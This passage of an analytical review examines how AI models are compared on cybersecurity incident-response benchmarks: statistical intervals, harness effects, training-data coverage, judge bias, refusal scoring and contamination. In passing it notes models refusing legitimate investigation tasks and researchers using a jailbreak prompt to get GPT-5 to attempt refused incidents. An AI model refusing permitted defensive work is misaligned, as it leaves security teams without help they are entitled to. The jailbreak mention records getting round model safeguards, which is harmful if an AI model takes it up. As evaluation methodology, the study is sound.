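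For simple success rates, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian one. The Wilson intervals are 1% to 35% for GPT-4, 9% to 53% for GPT-4o, and 0% to 56% for GPT-4 on the three hard machines. Free statistics software calculates these intervals in one line, so there is little reason to use the older formula on a dozen machines.

Miller also recommends working out before the test how many questions it needs. If the true whole-task success rates are 8% and 25%, a test would need about 75 machines to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, more than six times as many as Lin and colleagues had. For the same chance with the sub-task difference, it would need about 180 sub-tasks if their results were independent, or about 540 sub-tasks on 50 machines if results from the same machine had a correlation of 0.2.

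### What the paired results would add

All these calculations treat the two models as if they had taken different tests. In fact they worked on the same machines, and a sub-task that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. If we compare them sub-task by sub-task, some of this shared difficulty cancels out. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as:

SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

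Here r is the correlation between the two models' results. At r = 0.5, the standard error of the 13.8-point gain falls from 5.8 to about 4.1 points without any more tests.

For results that are either right or wrong, the standard paired method is McNemar's test. It ignores the sub-tasks that both models completed and those that both failed, because they can't show which model is better. If GPT-4o alone completed b sub-tasks and GPT-4 alone completed c, then:

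z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

By convention, a z above 1.96 is statistically significant. We know that b − c is 18, but not the number of reversals, which are sub-tasks that GPT-4 completed and GPT-4o failed. There could be anywhere from 0 to 36, since GPT-4o failed 36 sub-tasks in total.

| Only GPT-4 completed (c) | Only GPT-4o completed (b) | z | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 4.2 | 8 to 20 points |
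| 7 | 25 | 3.2 | 6 to 22 points |
| 21 | 39 | 2.3 | 2 to 25 points |
| 36 | 54 | 1.9 | −0.3 to 28 points |

The same published totals are therefore compatible with both overwhelming evidence and a result that just misses significance. The third row shows roughly what we would see if the two models' results were unrelated. Two models from the same company probably agree more than that, so the true result is likely to be somewhere in the first three rows.

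Clustering weakens the paired result too. If the differences between the models have a correlation of 0.2 within each machine, every z in the table shrinks by a factor of 1.7, to between 1.1 and 2.5. Miller gives a formula that accounts for both pairing and clustering, but it requires both models' results on every sub-task.

The difference in the number of machines solved is not statistically significant, even when the results are paired by machine. GPT-4 solved one medium machine, and GPT-4o solved one machine in each tier. If both solved the same medium machine, GPT-4o solved two machines that GPT-4 did not, and GPT-4 solved none that GPT-4o did not. By chance, both of those successes would go to the same model half the time (p = 0.5). If they solved different medium machines, the count is three to one and p is about 0.63.

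### Noise from one run to the next

A model's answers also vary when it repeats the same task. In the trial with 35 machines, all five runs used the same version of GPT-4o and the same harness, yet on 15 machines the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A comparison based on one run per machine could easily have produced the opposite result on some of these.

*evalci* (2026), which presents a free program for comparing models, warns that scores from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Lin and colleagues give one completion count per model and no measure of spread. They ran GPT-4o ten times on each machine to measure its speed, so they may already have the data to calculate the spread.

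The remedy is to repeat each task and average the results. In Miller's worked example, where tasks are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, two runs per task reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. Further runs can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of tasks. Miller also warns against treating repeated runs as new questions.

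Lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, makes repeated runs more alike but can make the score less reliable. A model that would have solved one task on 60% of runs and another on 40% may now always solve the first and never solve the second, so small differences between tasks become all-or-nothing results. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance that repeated runs cannot remove.

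*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% smaller than they should be. The paper also recommends a null test, in which the tester uses the comparison method on two sets of answers from the same model. If the method finds a difference between those sets, nobody should trust the differences it finds between two models.

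### Did GPT-4 know less about incidents?

Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement, if it is real, to coverage, meaning how much information a model's training data contains about the attacks, tools and responses a task involves. They say GPT-4 had a smaller training dataset than GPT-4o and covered fewer kinds of incident, and that OpenAI also notes this limitation on its website. For this they cite OpenAI's general page about its API.

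OpenAI's documents on the two models don't support the claim. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds details of how OpenAI built the training dataset, citing competition and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the kinds of data used to train GPT-4o, including web pages, code, mathematics, images and audio, but gives no total size or breakdown by subject. It also says GPT-4o matches GPT-4 Turbo, a later and cheaper version of GPT-4, on English text and code. We wouldn't expect this if GPT-4o's main advantage were a much broader knowledge of text, although GPT-4 Turbo may have known more than the original GPT-4.

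The documents are also confusing about knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page gives October 2023 and its *GPT-4* page gives December 2023, so the older model appears to have more recent knowledge. But an OpenAI model list assigns the December date to every GPT-4 snapshot (a fixed, dated version of a model), including those named for 14 March and 13 June 2023, which can't have been trained on data from later that year. Lin and colleagues use April 2023 for GPT-4, and by their count 10 of the 12 machines came out after both models' cutoffs.

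GPT-4o may well have had better coverage of security incidents, since its training data seems to end about six months later than GPT-4's. Lin and colleagues present this as a documented fact, but outsiders can only guess at it.

### What the failures suggest

We can use the causes that Lin and colleagues assigned to the failed sub-tasks as an indirect check. The last column of the table shows what we would expect from GPT-4o if it had made a third fewer mistakes of every kind.

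| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 reduced by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad strategy | 20 | 14 | 13.3 |
| Wrong command | 11 | 10 | 7.3 |
| Overlooked important information | 7 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Wrong guidance | 8 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Misread a result | 5 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Lost track of earlier context | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Total | 54 | 36 | 36 |

The fall in wrong guidance from eight to two fits the coverage explanation best. For example, better knowledge of Windows logging would have prevented the wrong event numbers for the stored-key question, although GPT-4o made that mistake too.

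Wrong commands fell only from 11 with GPT-4 to 10 with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o had learned much more about incident response, we should see a clearer improvement here, because choosing a command depends on knowledge at least as much as giving guidance does. For instance, using `net user` to find hidden accounts was a failure of knowledge.

Bad strategy is harder to interpret, because a model might plan badly either because its training included too little about investigations or because it reasons badly about what it knows. One model searched for the word "flag", which looks more like a habit learned from security contests than a gap in its knowledge.

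The differences are too small to favour any explanation. GPT-4o's counts are all within about three of the last column, and a chi-squared test of the two mixes of causes gives a p-value of about 0.7. The labels also depend on judgement, such as whether a failed search for a hidden account was a wrong command or a bad strategy. Moving three or four sub-tasks between categories would change the pattern of differences.

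The results with the IRCopilot harness are stronger evidence against the coverage explanation. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that IRCopilot doesn't expand what the model learned in training, but GPT-4 completed about 114 sub-tasks with it. That is 50% more than GPT-4 completed without it, and also more than GPT-4o completed without it. Unless the prompts supplied the missing facts, GPT-4 must already have known enough to complete most of the sub-tasks it had failed. The prompts do contain some expert advice on what to check first, which may explain part of the gain.

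### Other possible causes

GPT-4o's larger context limit, the amount of text a model can take in at once, could explain its whole gain over GPT-4. OpenAI lists a limit of 8,192 tokens (short pieces of words) for GPT-4 and 128,000 for GPT-4o. Long logs would quickly fill GPT-4's context, and the model would then lose the beginning of the investigation. The failure counts offer little support for this explanation, since each model lost track of earlier context three times. But some of the other failures may have had the same cause, because a model that no longer has the relevant log line in its context might overlook it or choose a bad next step.

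Lin and colleagues name their GPT-4o snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but not their GPT-4 one, and the details they give conflict. They report that GPT-4o cost a twelfth as much as GPT-4. That matches the original GPT-4, which cost $30 per million input tokens against $2.50 for GPT-4o, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page lists $10. But they also give GPT-4's knowledge cutoff as April 2023, which is the cutoff of gpt-4-1106-preview, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). If they used that version, both models could take in 128,000 tokens, so context length can't explain any difference in their results. The price is probably the better clue, because Lin and colleagues may have copied the cutoff from a general list.

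GPT-4o might have become better at following instructions without learning anything new about security. After the initial training on text, developers train a model further to do what users ask. Lin and colleagues told the models not to use external automated tools, and a model that ignores such instructions will waste steps however much it knows.

**The human executor.** The same person may have carried out both models' instructions on the same machine. If GPT-4 was tested first, that person would already have known where the evidence was when testing GPT-4o, and might have copied back more useful output without noticing. Lin and colleagues don't report the order. But replacing the human with an automated agent would have put GPT-4 at a further disadvantage, because OpenAI lists function calling, the usual way for a model to operate tools, as unsupported for GPT-4.

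### An experiment to separate the causes

A tester can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks* offers a precedent, using puzzles about patterns in strings of letters. Critics of earlier work had published the puzzles, so GPT-4 might have seen them in training. To check, the researchers ran two GPT-4 snapshots, one with a training cutoff before the puzzles came out and one with a cutoff after. Both did badly without the ability to run code, so it seems unlikely that the later model had learned the answers.

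For incident response, the tester could compare GPT-4, GPT-4o limited to 8,192 tokens of context, and GPT-4o with its full context. The tester would run each one separately with two information sheets. One sheet would contain general security facts, such as where Windows records hidden accounts and which event number covers stored keys, but nothing about the machine under investigation. The other would be equally long but irrelevant, to control for the space that any extra text takes up in GPT-4's small context.

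| Explanation | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The fact sheet helps GPT-4 much more than GPT-4o |
| Context length | GPT-4o loses most of its lead when limited to 8,192 tokens |
| Planning | GPT-4 catches up when both models get an expert's plan |
| Instruction following | GPT-4 still trails with the plan, the facts and equal context |
| Snapshot | Versions of the same model differ as much as GPT-4 and GPT-4o do |
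| Run-to-run variation | Two sets of runs of one snapshot differ by about 18 sub-tasks |

The fact sheet and the shorter context might each account for part of the gap, so the tester should try them together.

Running six combinations five times on each of 12 machines would require 360 investigations. GPT-4o took about 20 minutes in total to produce its responses for all 12 machines, so 30 passes would take about ten hours at that speed. The human executor would need far more time, so an automated harness would make the experiment much easier.

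OpenAI has shut down GPT-4, so outsiders can probably no longer run this experiment on the original pair, although OpenAI offers some developers paid access to retired models. The design works equally well for comparing GPT-4o with its replacement, if the tester limits the newer model to the older one's context length.

### What a paper should report

A reader can check a claim that one version is better than another if the paper includes the following:

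- **The exact snapshots**, the dates of the runs, the context limits and the temperature. "GPT-4" alone could mean models that differ sixteenfold in how much text they can take in.
- **A results file with one row per sub-task and run**, listing the machine, the tier and whether each model succeeded. For one run of this benchmark, that is a table of 130 rows. Readers could count the reversals and measure the clustering themselves.
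- **The paired difference with its interval**, corrected for clustering, and the number of machines next to the number of sub-tasks. For whole machines, the paper should use a method suited to small samples.
- **Several runs of each model**, including a comparison of one model with itself.
- **The executor's instructions and the order of the tests.** The order should be random, preferably with a different person for each model on any one machine.
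- **Failure causes from two people** who don't know which model they are judging, with a figure for how often they agree.
- **A source for every statement about training data.** If the developer hasn't published the information, the paper should call its explanation a hypothesis and name the experiment that would test it.

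## Following many releases on one scale

A comparison of two versions goes out of date when the next model is released. A SOC that reviews its choice of model every year, or a builder who runs a public leaderboard, needs scores that stay comparable over dozens of releases. Scores are comparable only if nothing but the model changes. Six other things can affect them: the tasks, the harness, the tools an agent can use, the agent's budget of steps and money, the judge that grades the agent's reports, and the rule for scoring tasks the agent refuses.

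The simplest safeguard is to rerun one old model whenever a new one joins the leaderboard. If the old model's score moves by more than its usual variation between runs, something in the test other than the model has changed. The old model should have open weights (files that anyone can download and keep), because companies withdraw models without them. Jajodia and colleagues couldn't run Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their newest tasks because Anthropic had retired it in October 2025.

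### A harness can matter more than a new model

Without a harness, GPT-4o completed 94 of the 130 sub-tasks set by Lin and colleagues, 18 more than GPT-4. Inside the IRCopilot harness, it completed 128, or 34 more. If a leaderboard had listed GPT-4 without the harness and GPT-4o with it, the new release would have appeared to complete 52 more sub-tasks, and about two-thirds of that gain would have come from the harness.

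Scores on tests of attacking ability also depend on the harness. The American consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. In Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 47.0% in Google's own harness, Gemini CLI, and 44.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 43.8% in Claude Code, so Gemini leads by 3.2 points when each model runs in its own company's harness and by 0.9 points when both run in Claude Code.

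Running every model in the same harness removes this problem but creates a subtler one, because a harness doesn't help all models equally. Jajodia and colleagues switched off the part of their harness that summarises long tool output:

| Task type | Summaries | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis | On | 58.9% | 75.7% | 16.8 points |
| Malware analysis | Off | 43.3% | 77.2% | 33.9 points |
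| Memory forensics | On | 57.0% | 76.3% | 19.3 points |
| Memory forensics | Off | 37.1% | 64.9% | 27.8 points |

In malware analysis, the measured gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 doubles when the summaries are turned off. Without them, GPT-4o filled its context window on 11 of the 25 incidents, while GPT-5, whose window is about three times as large, never did. Similarly, prompting the model to reason before each action raised GPT-4o's malware score from 30.6% to 58.9% but made little difference to GPT-5, which reasons without being prompted. A harness that compensates for the weaknesses of 2024's models will therefore understate the progress since then.

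Guidance that helps one model can hurt another, which can change how they rank. When Wang and colleagues gave agents their written investigation routine, Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence rose from 68% to 88%. But detection by GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell by 12 points on one server and 11 on another, probably because the model stopped looking once it had worked through the routine's categories.

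A benchmark builder can deal with this by publishing two scores for each model. One comes from a plain harness that stays the same for years, so changes in the score reflect changes in the models. The other comes from the best harness available at the time and is closer to the performance a SOC could get.

### Ceilings and relative gains

Lin and colleagues report that IRCopilot raised GPT-4 to 150% of its earlier sub-task score and o1 to 114%. Because o1 had already completed 113 of the 130 sub-tasks, even a perfect score would have been only 115% of its earlier one, so the difference doesn't show that weaker models benefit more.

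| Model | Without IRCopilot | With IRCopilot | Relative score | Highest possible | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76 | 114 | 150% | 171% | 38 of 54 (70%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85 | 117 | 138% | 153% | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 128 | 136% | 138% | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 108 | 128 or 129 | 119% | 120% | 20 or 21 of 22 (91–95%) |
| o1 | 113 | 129 | 114% | 115% | 16 of 17 (94%) |

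(The harness scores for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude follow from the published percentages.)

The last column reverses the conclusion, since IRCopilot removed a larger share of the three stronger models' failures. That doesn't settle the question either, because these models are at the ceiling, so close to full marks that the benchmark can no longer separate them. Nobody knows how much more the harness might have helped them on harder incidents. The results do show that it helped all five models.

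The ceiling also hides differences between models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were up to 19 sub-tasks apart without the harness, but are within one of each other with it. They still differ in price. By Lin and colleagues' figures, one pass over the 12 machines cost about $44 with o1 and $5 with GPT-4o, and o1 completed one more sub-task.

Any later model can beat GPT-4o in this harness by at most two sub-tasks, so the sub-task score is useless for ranking the models of 2026. Whole-task success leaves more room for improvement, since GPT-4o completed only 43 of its 60 full runs on what appear to be the same machines. Benchmark builders can therefore keep an old benchmark useful for longer by counting complete runs over several attempts.

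Models can reach a new test's ceiling almost at once. The UK's AI Security Institute recently built its most difficult cyber range yet, a practice network for models to attack. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in its first round. To last, a scale should include some incidents that no current model can handle.

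### Tasks, budgets and tools that drift

Even a benchmark whose tasks look fixed can change between rounds of testing. Jajodia and colleagues break down scores by ATT&CK tactic for two older models and two newer ones. On Defense Evasion, GPT-4o scores 51.28% and GPT-5 scores 74.07%. Their table lists 39 questions for this tactic. GPT-4o's score matches 20 correct answers out of 39, but no whole number out of 39 gives GPT-5's score. The simplest match is 20 out of 27, so the apparent improvement may partly reflect a change in the questions.

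The other tactics show the same pattern. On Execution, the table lists 34 questions, but the two newer models' score of 81.40% fits 35 out of 43. Somebody probably relabelled questions between the tests of the older and newer models. If so, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both answered 20 Defense Evasion questions correctly, and the 23-point rise comes entirely from the smaller number of questions. The overall scores are more reliable because they don't depend on the labels.

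A fixed turn limit can become unfair to newer models. SIABench gives its agent a limited number of turns for each question. GPT-4o ran out on only 0.4% of questions, partly because it gave up on 25.8% of them, while GPT-5 gave up on 0.4% and ran out on 3.9%. The limit caused more than a quarter of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failures. The newer models try more approaches before they stop, so the limit now lowers their scores, though it barely affected the older models. Benchmark builders should record how often each model reaches the limit and, if it happens often, raise the limit and rerun every model.

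Comparisons between models also depend on whether the budget is set in dollars or steps. Antipov reports that the average cost of one attempt at the capture-the-flag challenges in Sec-ACE ranged from 6 cents to $3.84. The cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, solved 63.4% of the challenges, more than any of the three most expensive models. A dollar limit would favour a model like this, while a step limit would not account for its low cost.

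The tools used in tests can change over time without anyone intending it. SIABench lets the agent install extra software, so an agent tested next year may download a newer version of a forensic program that reads files the old one couldn't. To prevent this, evaluators can save a complete copy of the working environment, including its tools, and start every test from that copy.

### Eleven steps between releases

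SecRespond is the best source for following releases because Wang and colleagues tested 23 models from eight series under the same conditions. The table shows every case in which a newer model replaced an older one of the same kind:

| Models | Detection | Repair planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 69.5%, 78.2%, 79.0% | 56.4%, 58.0%, 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 | 69.7%, 74.7% | 61.2%, 59.1% |
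| GPT-5.2 Pro, 5.4 Pro | 66.2%, 72.5% | 37.1%, 40.7% |
| GPT-5.4, 5.5 | 60.7%, 70.7% | 33.2%, 36.0% |
| GLM-5, 5.1 | 64.9%, 76.3% | 45.9%, 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, V4 Pro | 59.2%, 73.2% | 43.6%, 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 3.6, 3.7 Plus | 63.5%, 68.4%, 75.6% | 44.0%, 48.3%, 58.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, K2.6 | 62.1%, 65.8% | 50.7%, 43.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, M2.7 | 52.4%, 60.1% | 32.9%, 40.0% |

Detection rose in all 11 steps, by an average of about 7 points. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of 11 rises would be about 1 in 2,000, so the trend is convincing even though some single steps are small. Planning rose in nine of the 11 steps, by an average of about 5 points, so it isn't catching up with detection.

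The two falls in planning are less certain than the overall trend. Kimi K2.6 averaged 7.7 points lower than K2.5 on planning, but that average combines a 37-point loss on the Redis server with a 19-point gain on the server where the attacker escaped from a Docker container. With swings this large on single servers, ten servers are too few to tell whether K2.6 is the worse planner.

Wang and colleagues also count Gemini as an exception to the general improvement, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below Gemini 3 Flash on both measures. But Pro and Flash are different product lines, with Flash built for speed and low cost. The result is a reason not to choose a model by price or version number, but it is weak evidence of how Gemini changed from one release to the next.

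Whether a new version scores higher or lower than the previous one also depends on the test. On Wiz's mostly attack-oriented tasks, Opus 4.7 scores 3.8 points below Opus 4.6 in the same harness. It does better on web security and worse on code, APIs, and cloud systems.

SIABench covers an earlier period. Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models and describe continuous progress over 18 months:

| Model | Average score per incident | Incidents fully solved (of 25) |
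|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.7% | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.0% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 49.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.6% | 1 |
| o3-mini | 41.1% | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.5% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 0 |

Progress is clear within the Claude and GPT families but not uniform. On the one hard memory-forensics incident, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered eight of 15 questions, while the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered five and GPT-5 four. Scores also depend on model size. The three Llama models came out together but scored between 7.0% and 23.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini is newer than GPT-4o but smaller, and scored 17 points lower. A chart that plots scores against release dates should therefore connect only models of the same kind.

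### A refusal can decide the ranking

Claude Opus 4.7 took first place on SecRespond after Wang and colleagues left out the one server that it refused to investigate. The table compares Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6, which completed all ten servers, under three rules:

| Rule | Detection: Opus 4.6 | Detection: Opus 4.7 | Planning: Opus 4.6 | Planning: Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the refused server out for Opus 4.7 only | 78.2% | 79.0% | 58.0% | 65.7% |
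| Leave it out for both | 77.9% | 79.0% | 57.6% | 65.7% |
| Count the refusal as zero | 78.2% | 71.1% | 58.0% | 59.2% |

If the refusal counts as zero, Opus 4.7 falls from first to eighth in detection. It stays slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 in planning because its lead on the other nine servers was large.

Leaving a task out for only one model is the hardest rule to defend, because the models are then scored on different tasks. The refused server was harder than most. The other 22 models averaged 58% for detection on it, compared with an average of about 67% over the whole benchmark. Without that server, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score would rise from 69.7% to 72.9%. Opus 4.6 happened to do well on that server, so the omission made little difference to the comparison between the two Opus models.

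The right rule for scoring refusals depends on the question. For a SOC that would run Opus 4.7 as it is, a refusal during an incident is a failure and should count as zero. A researcher who wants to know whether the newer model understands incidents better should compare both models on the same nine servers. A leaderboard can publish both figures along with the number of refusals.

The policy on refusals also has to be the same for every model. If Jajodia and colleagues had left out the incidents that GPT-5 refused without a jailbreak, GPT-5's average would have covered fewer incidents, and its lead over GPT-4o might have been different.

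In Sec-ACE, Yang and Karbasi report no attack results for ten of their 28 models, in eight cases because the provider refused attack tasks or doesn't serve them. These ten models have seven of the eight best defence scores. The top model in attack is therefore only the best of the 18 with results, and an average over attack and defence would exclude most of the models that score best in defence.

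### When the judges are also contestants

SecRespond used Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro as judges, and all three were also among the models evaluated. Opus 4.7, which ranked first, therefore helped to grade its own reports. Wang and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the average of all three and found no clear favouritism.

A builder could also exclude each judge from grading its own developer's models, but this would create a new bias. GPT models, for example, would score higher without the strict GPT judge. The builder would first have to correct for how strict each judge is on average.

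Skill at investigating and skill at grading seem fairly separate. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second to last in detection, yet its grades agreed closely with the other judges' grades. A judge has the experts' checklist and only needs to recognise a correct finding, which is easier than making one.

Changing judges is a bigger threat to a long-running scale. Wang and colleagues argue that differences in judges' strictness don't affect the ranking because they affect all models alike. That holds as long as the same three judges grade every model. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.4 Pro and the builder replaced it with a judge that scored 6 points higher on average, every later model would gain 2 points, which is more than the 0.8 points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the published detection scores.

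This problem is easy to fix if the builder has kept the agents' reports, because the new panel can regrade them even when the models that wrote them no longer exist. For a while, both panels should grade every new report, so that readers can see how much the change of panel affects the scores.

### Standings in late 2026

The newest published standings for incident investigation come from Sec-ACE, for which Yang and Karbasi give results up to 10 November:

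| Work | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Incident investigation | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Attacks on live vulnerable systems | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Repair of vulnerable software | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

No model leads in everything, so the first row is more useful to a SOC than an overall rank. Antipov reports that the best score on questions about hunting for threats in Windows activity records is 64.3%, a weakness the first row doesn't show. A SOC that mostly protects Windows computers should expect worse performance than the headline figure suggests.

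Other companies have recently started similar leaderboards. In September, *Artificial Analysis Cyber Index tests defensive AI security models* (Daws, 2026) reported on one from the firm Artificial Analysis. GreyNoise, which records attacks on internet-facing systems, launched its AI Cyber Index on 12 November. It tests 46 models on 145 problems of three kinds: writing rules that detect malicious network traffic, writing rules that detect malicious files, and investigating attacks.

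Two features of the GreyNoise index suit a long-running scale. Software checks each model's detection rule or list of evidence against recorded data with known labels, so scoring doesn't depend on an LLM judge that could change over time. The index also reports refusal rates, time and cost separately from task performance. As with SIABench's triage cases, the index's scores are only as accurate as its labels, which come from GreyNoise itself.

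These standings can't simply continue the older ones, because the tests differ. Opus 4.6 scored 78.2% for detection on SecRespond and Opus 5.5 scores 76.6% on Sec-ACE, but this doesn't show that Claude has become slightly worse. On the Cyber Defense Benchmark from Simbian, a security vendor, Opus 4.6 came first among 11 models but found only 46% of the attack evidence per ATT&CK tactic, 32 points below its SecRespond score. The model is the same, so the gap comes from the tests. No model passed Simbian's benchmark, and Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) presents the results as evidence that models can't yet defend systems without significant help.

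### Linking an old test to a new one

If some models have scores on two tests, evaluators can use those scores to estimate how much harder one test is than the other, and then put models with a score on only one of the tests on the same scale. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with many general AI benchmarks in its Capabilities Index.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, took both the test by Lin and colleagues and the one by Jajodia and colleagues. Percentages are awkward for this purpose because a gain of 5 points means more at 90% than at 50%. The calculation therefore uses log-odds, the same scale as the ability and difficulty numbers in the Rasch model:

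log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction, and ln is the natural logarithm. The difference between a model's log-odds on the two tests estimates how much harder the second test is.

| Model | Lin and colleagues (no harness) | Jajodia and colleagues | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3% (0.96) | 57.9% (0.32) | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.1% (1.59) | 71.0% (0.90) | 0.69 |
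| GPT-5 | Not tested | 80.7% (1.43) | |

The two shared models yield almost the same value, averaging 0.67. Adding this to GPT-5's log-odds of 1.43 gives 2.10, which corresponds to 89%. GPT-5 would therefore complete about 116 of the 130 older sub-tasks without the harness, slightly more than o1's 113.

This is a rough estimate. Even if every question were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 108 to 121 sub-tasks, so the link is too imprecise to show whether GPT-5 is better than o1. The two shared models also agree closely partly by luck, because with this many questions their differences could easily have been half a point apart.

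The calculation also assumes that the two tests measure the same ability, although Lin and colleagues' test includes repairs and Jajodia and colleagues' test consists only of questions. It further assumes that both teams used the same snapshots of the shared models, and that moving from a human executor to an automated agent affects all models alike. The last assumption is doubtful for GPT-5, which had a larger context limit and a jailbreak prompt.

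The link also holds for only one harness. Inside IRCopilot, GPT-4o's score of 128 out of 130 sub-tasks has log-odds of 4.16, and one more sub-task would raise that to 4.86. Since one lucky answer near the maximum score can move the whole scale, anyone building the scale should link tests through models with middling scores.

A second example shows the risk of using too little data. Jajodia and colleagues also tested models on two small sets of newer exercises, published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. On the first, GPT-4o answered 25 of 68 questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 41. On the second, GPT-4o answered 15 of 20 and GPT-5 answered 17. Only GPT-4o was tested on both sets, so any link between them depends on its scores.

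In log-odds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 0.96 above GPT-4o and GPT-5 is 0.64 above it, so the link ranks GPT-5 below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on the main 25 incidents, which both models attempted, GPT-5 scored almost 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One more correct answer from GPT-5 on the 20 questions would have raised its lead over GPT-4o to 1.10 and put it above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only one shared model, there is also no second estimate to check the link against.

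The other way to link versions is with shared tasks, which are old incidents that the builder keeps when replacing the rest. The builder estimates each new model's ability from the shared tasks and uses that estimate to work out how hard the new incidents are. This requires results for every model on every task. Zhang and colleagues' results for Cybench are available in this form, as a complete grid of eight models and 40 challenges.

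The choice of which incidents to keep strongly affects the comparison between releases. On SecRespond's easiest server, the one with the Log4j flaw, the three Opus releases scored 85.9%, 88.4% and 88.4% for detection. Linking the releases through that server alone would hide most of the 9-point rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on the full benchmark. The server that Opus 4.7 refused couldn't link that model to the others, because there is no score for it there. The retained incidents should range from easy to hard, and the builder should check that none of them has become suspiciously easier for new models than the rest.

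## Checking what the model had already seen

An old incident can become easier for new models because somebody published the solution and the models were trained on it. This matters to a security operations center (SOC) that picks a model by its score on a public benchmark, since nobody will have published a solution to the SOC's next incident.

### Three ways to reach a correct answer

A model may have already seen the solution to the exact task it is being tested on, which is called contamination. For example, if a student's write-up in its training data names the attacker's address, the model can give the address without opening a log. Something like this probably happened with BOTS v1, a public set of investigation exercises from 2017 by Splunk, a maker of log-search software. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the questions without the logs or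 any tools, and it still earned 54.9% of the points.

The model may instead know a lot about this kind of attack (coverage). Wang and colleagues built their own Log4j server, so no write-up of it existed, yet the 23 models average 85% for detection there, compared with 67% over the whole benchmark. They attribute this to the models' knowledge of the famous Log4j flaw, but they didn't test that explanation.

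A model may instead work out the answer from the evidence. When Jajodia and colleagues asked which address had scanned a network for open ports, weaker models named the address with the most packets. Stronger models looked for an address that had tried many different ports, a method that also works on traffic nobody has written about. The model must still have learned from its training data what a port scan looks like.

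Gaps in a model's knowledge can also stop an investigation. In the test by Lin and colleagues, no model solved the stored-key question, because the models looked for other Windows events instead of event 5058, the one they needed. This looks more like a failure to recall a fact than a hallucination, which is what Lin and colleagues call it. A model could have found the right event by listing every event type in the log and reading the descriptions.

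### What IRCopilot's dates show

Lin and colleagues compared the date each machine came out with each model's knowledge cutoff:

| Model | Cutoff | Machines after cutoff | Machines before cutoff | Sub-tasks completed, no harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 10 | 2 | 76 of 130 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 10 | 2 | 94 of 130 |
| o1 | October 2023 | 10 | 2 | 113 of 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 3 | 9 | 108 of 130 |
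| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 0 | 12 | 85 of 130 |

In 33 of the 60 pairs of model and machine, the machine is newer than the model's cutoff. This is only limited reassurance, because 30 of those pairs are the same ten machines counted once for each of the three OpenAI models.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 all have the same split, so the machines' dates don't explain why GPT-4o completed 18 more sub-tasks than GPT-4, or why o1 completed 37 more than GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 could have seen write-ups of all 12 machines, which may have raised its score, but it still completed nine fewer sub-tasks than GPT-4o.

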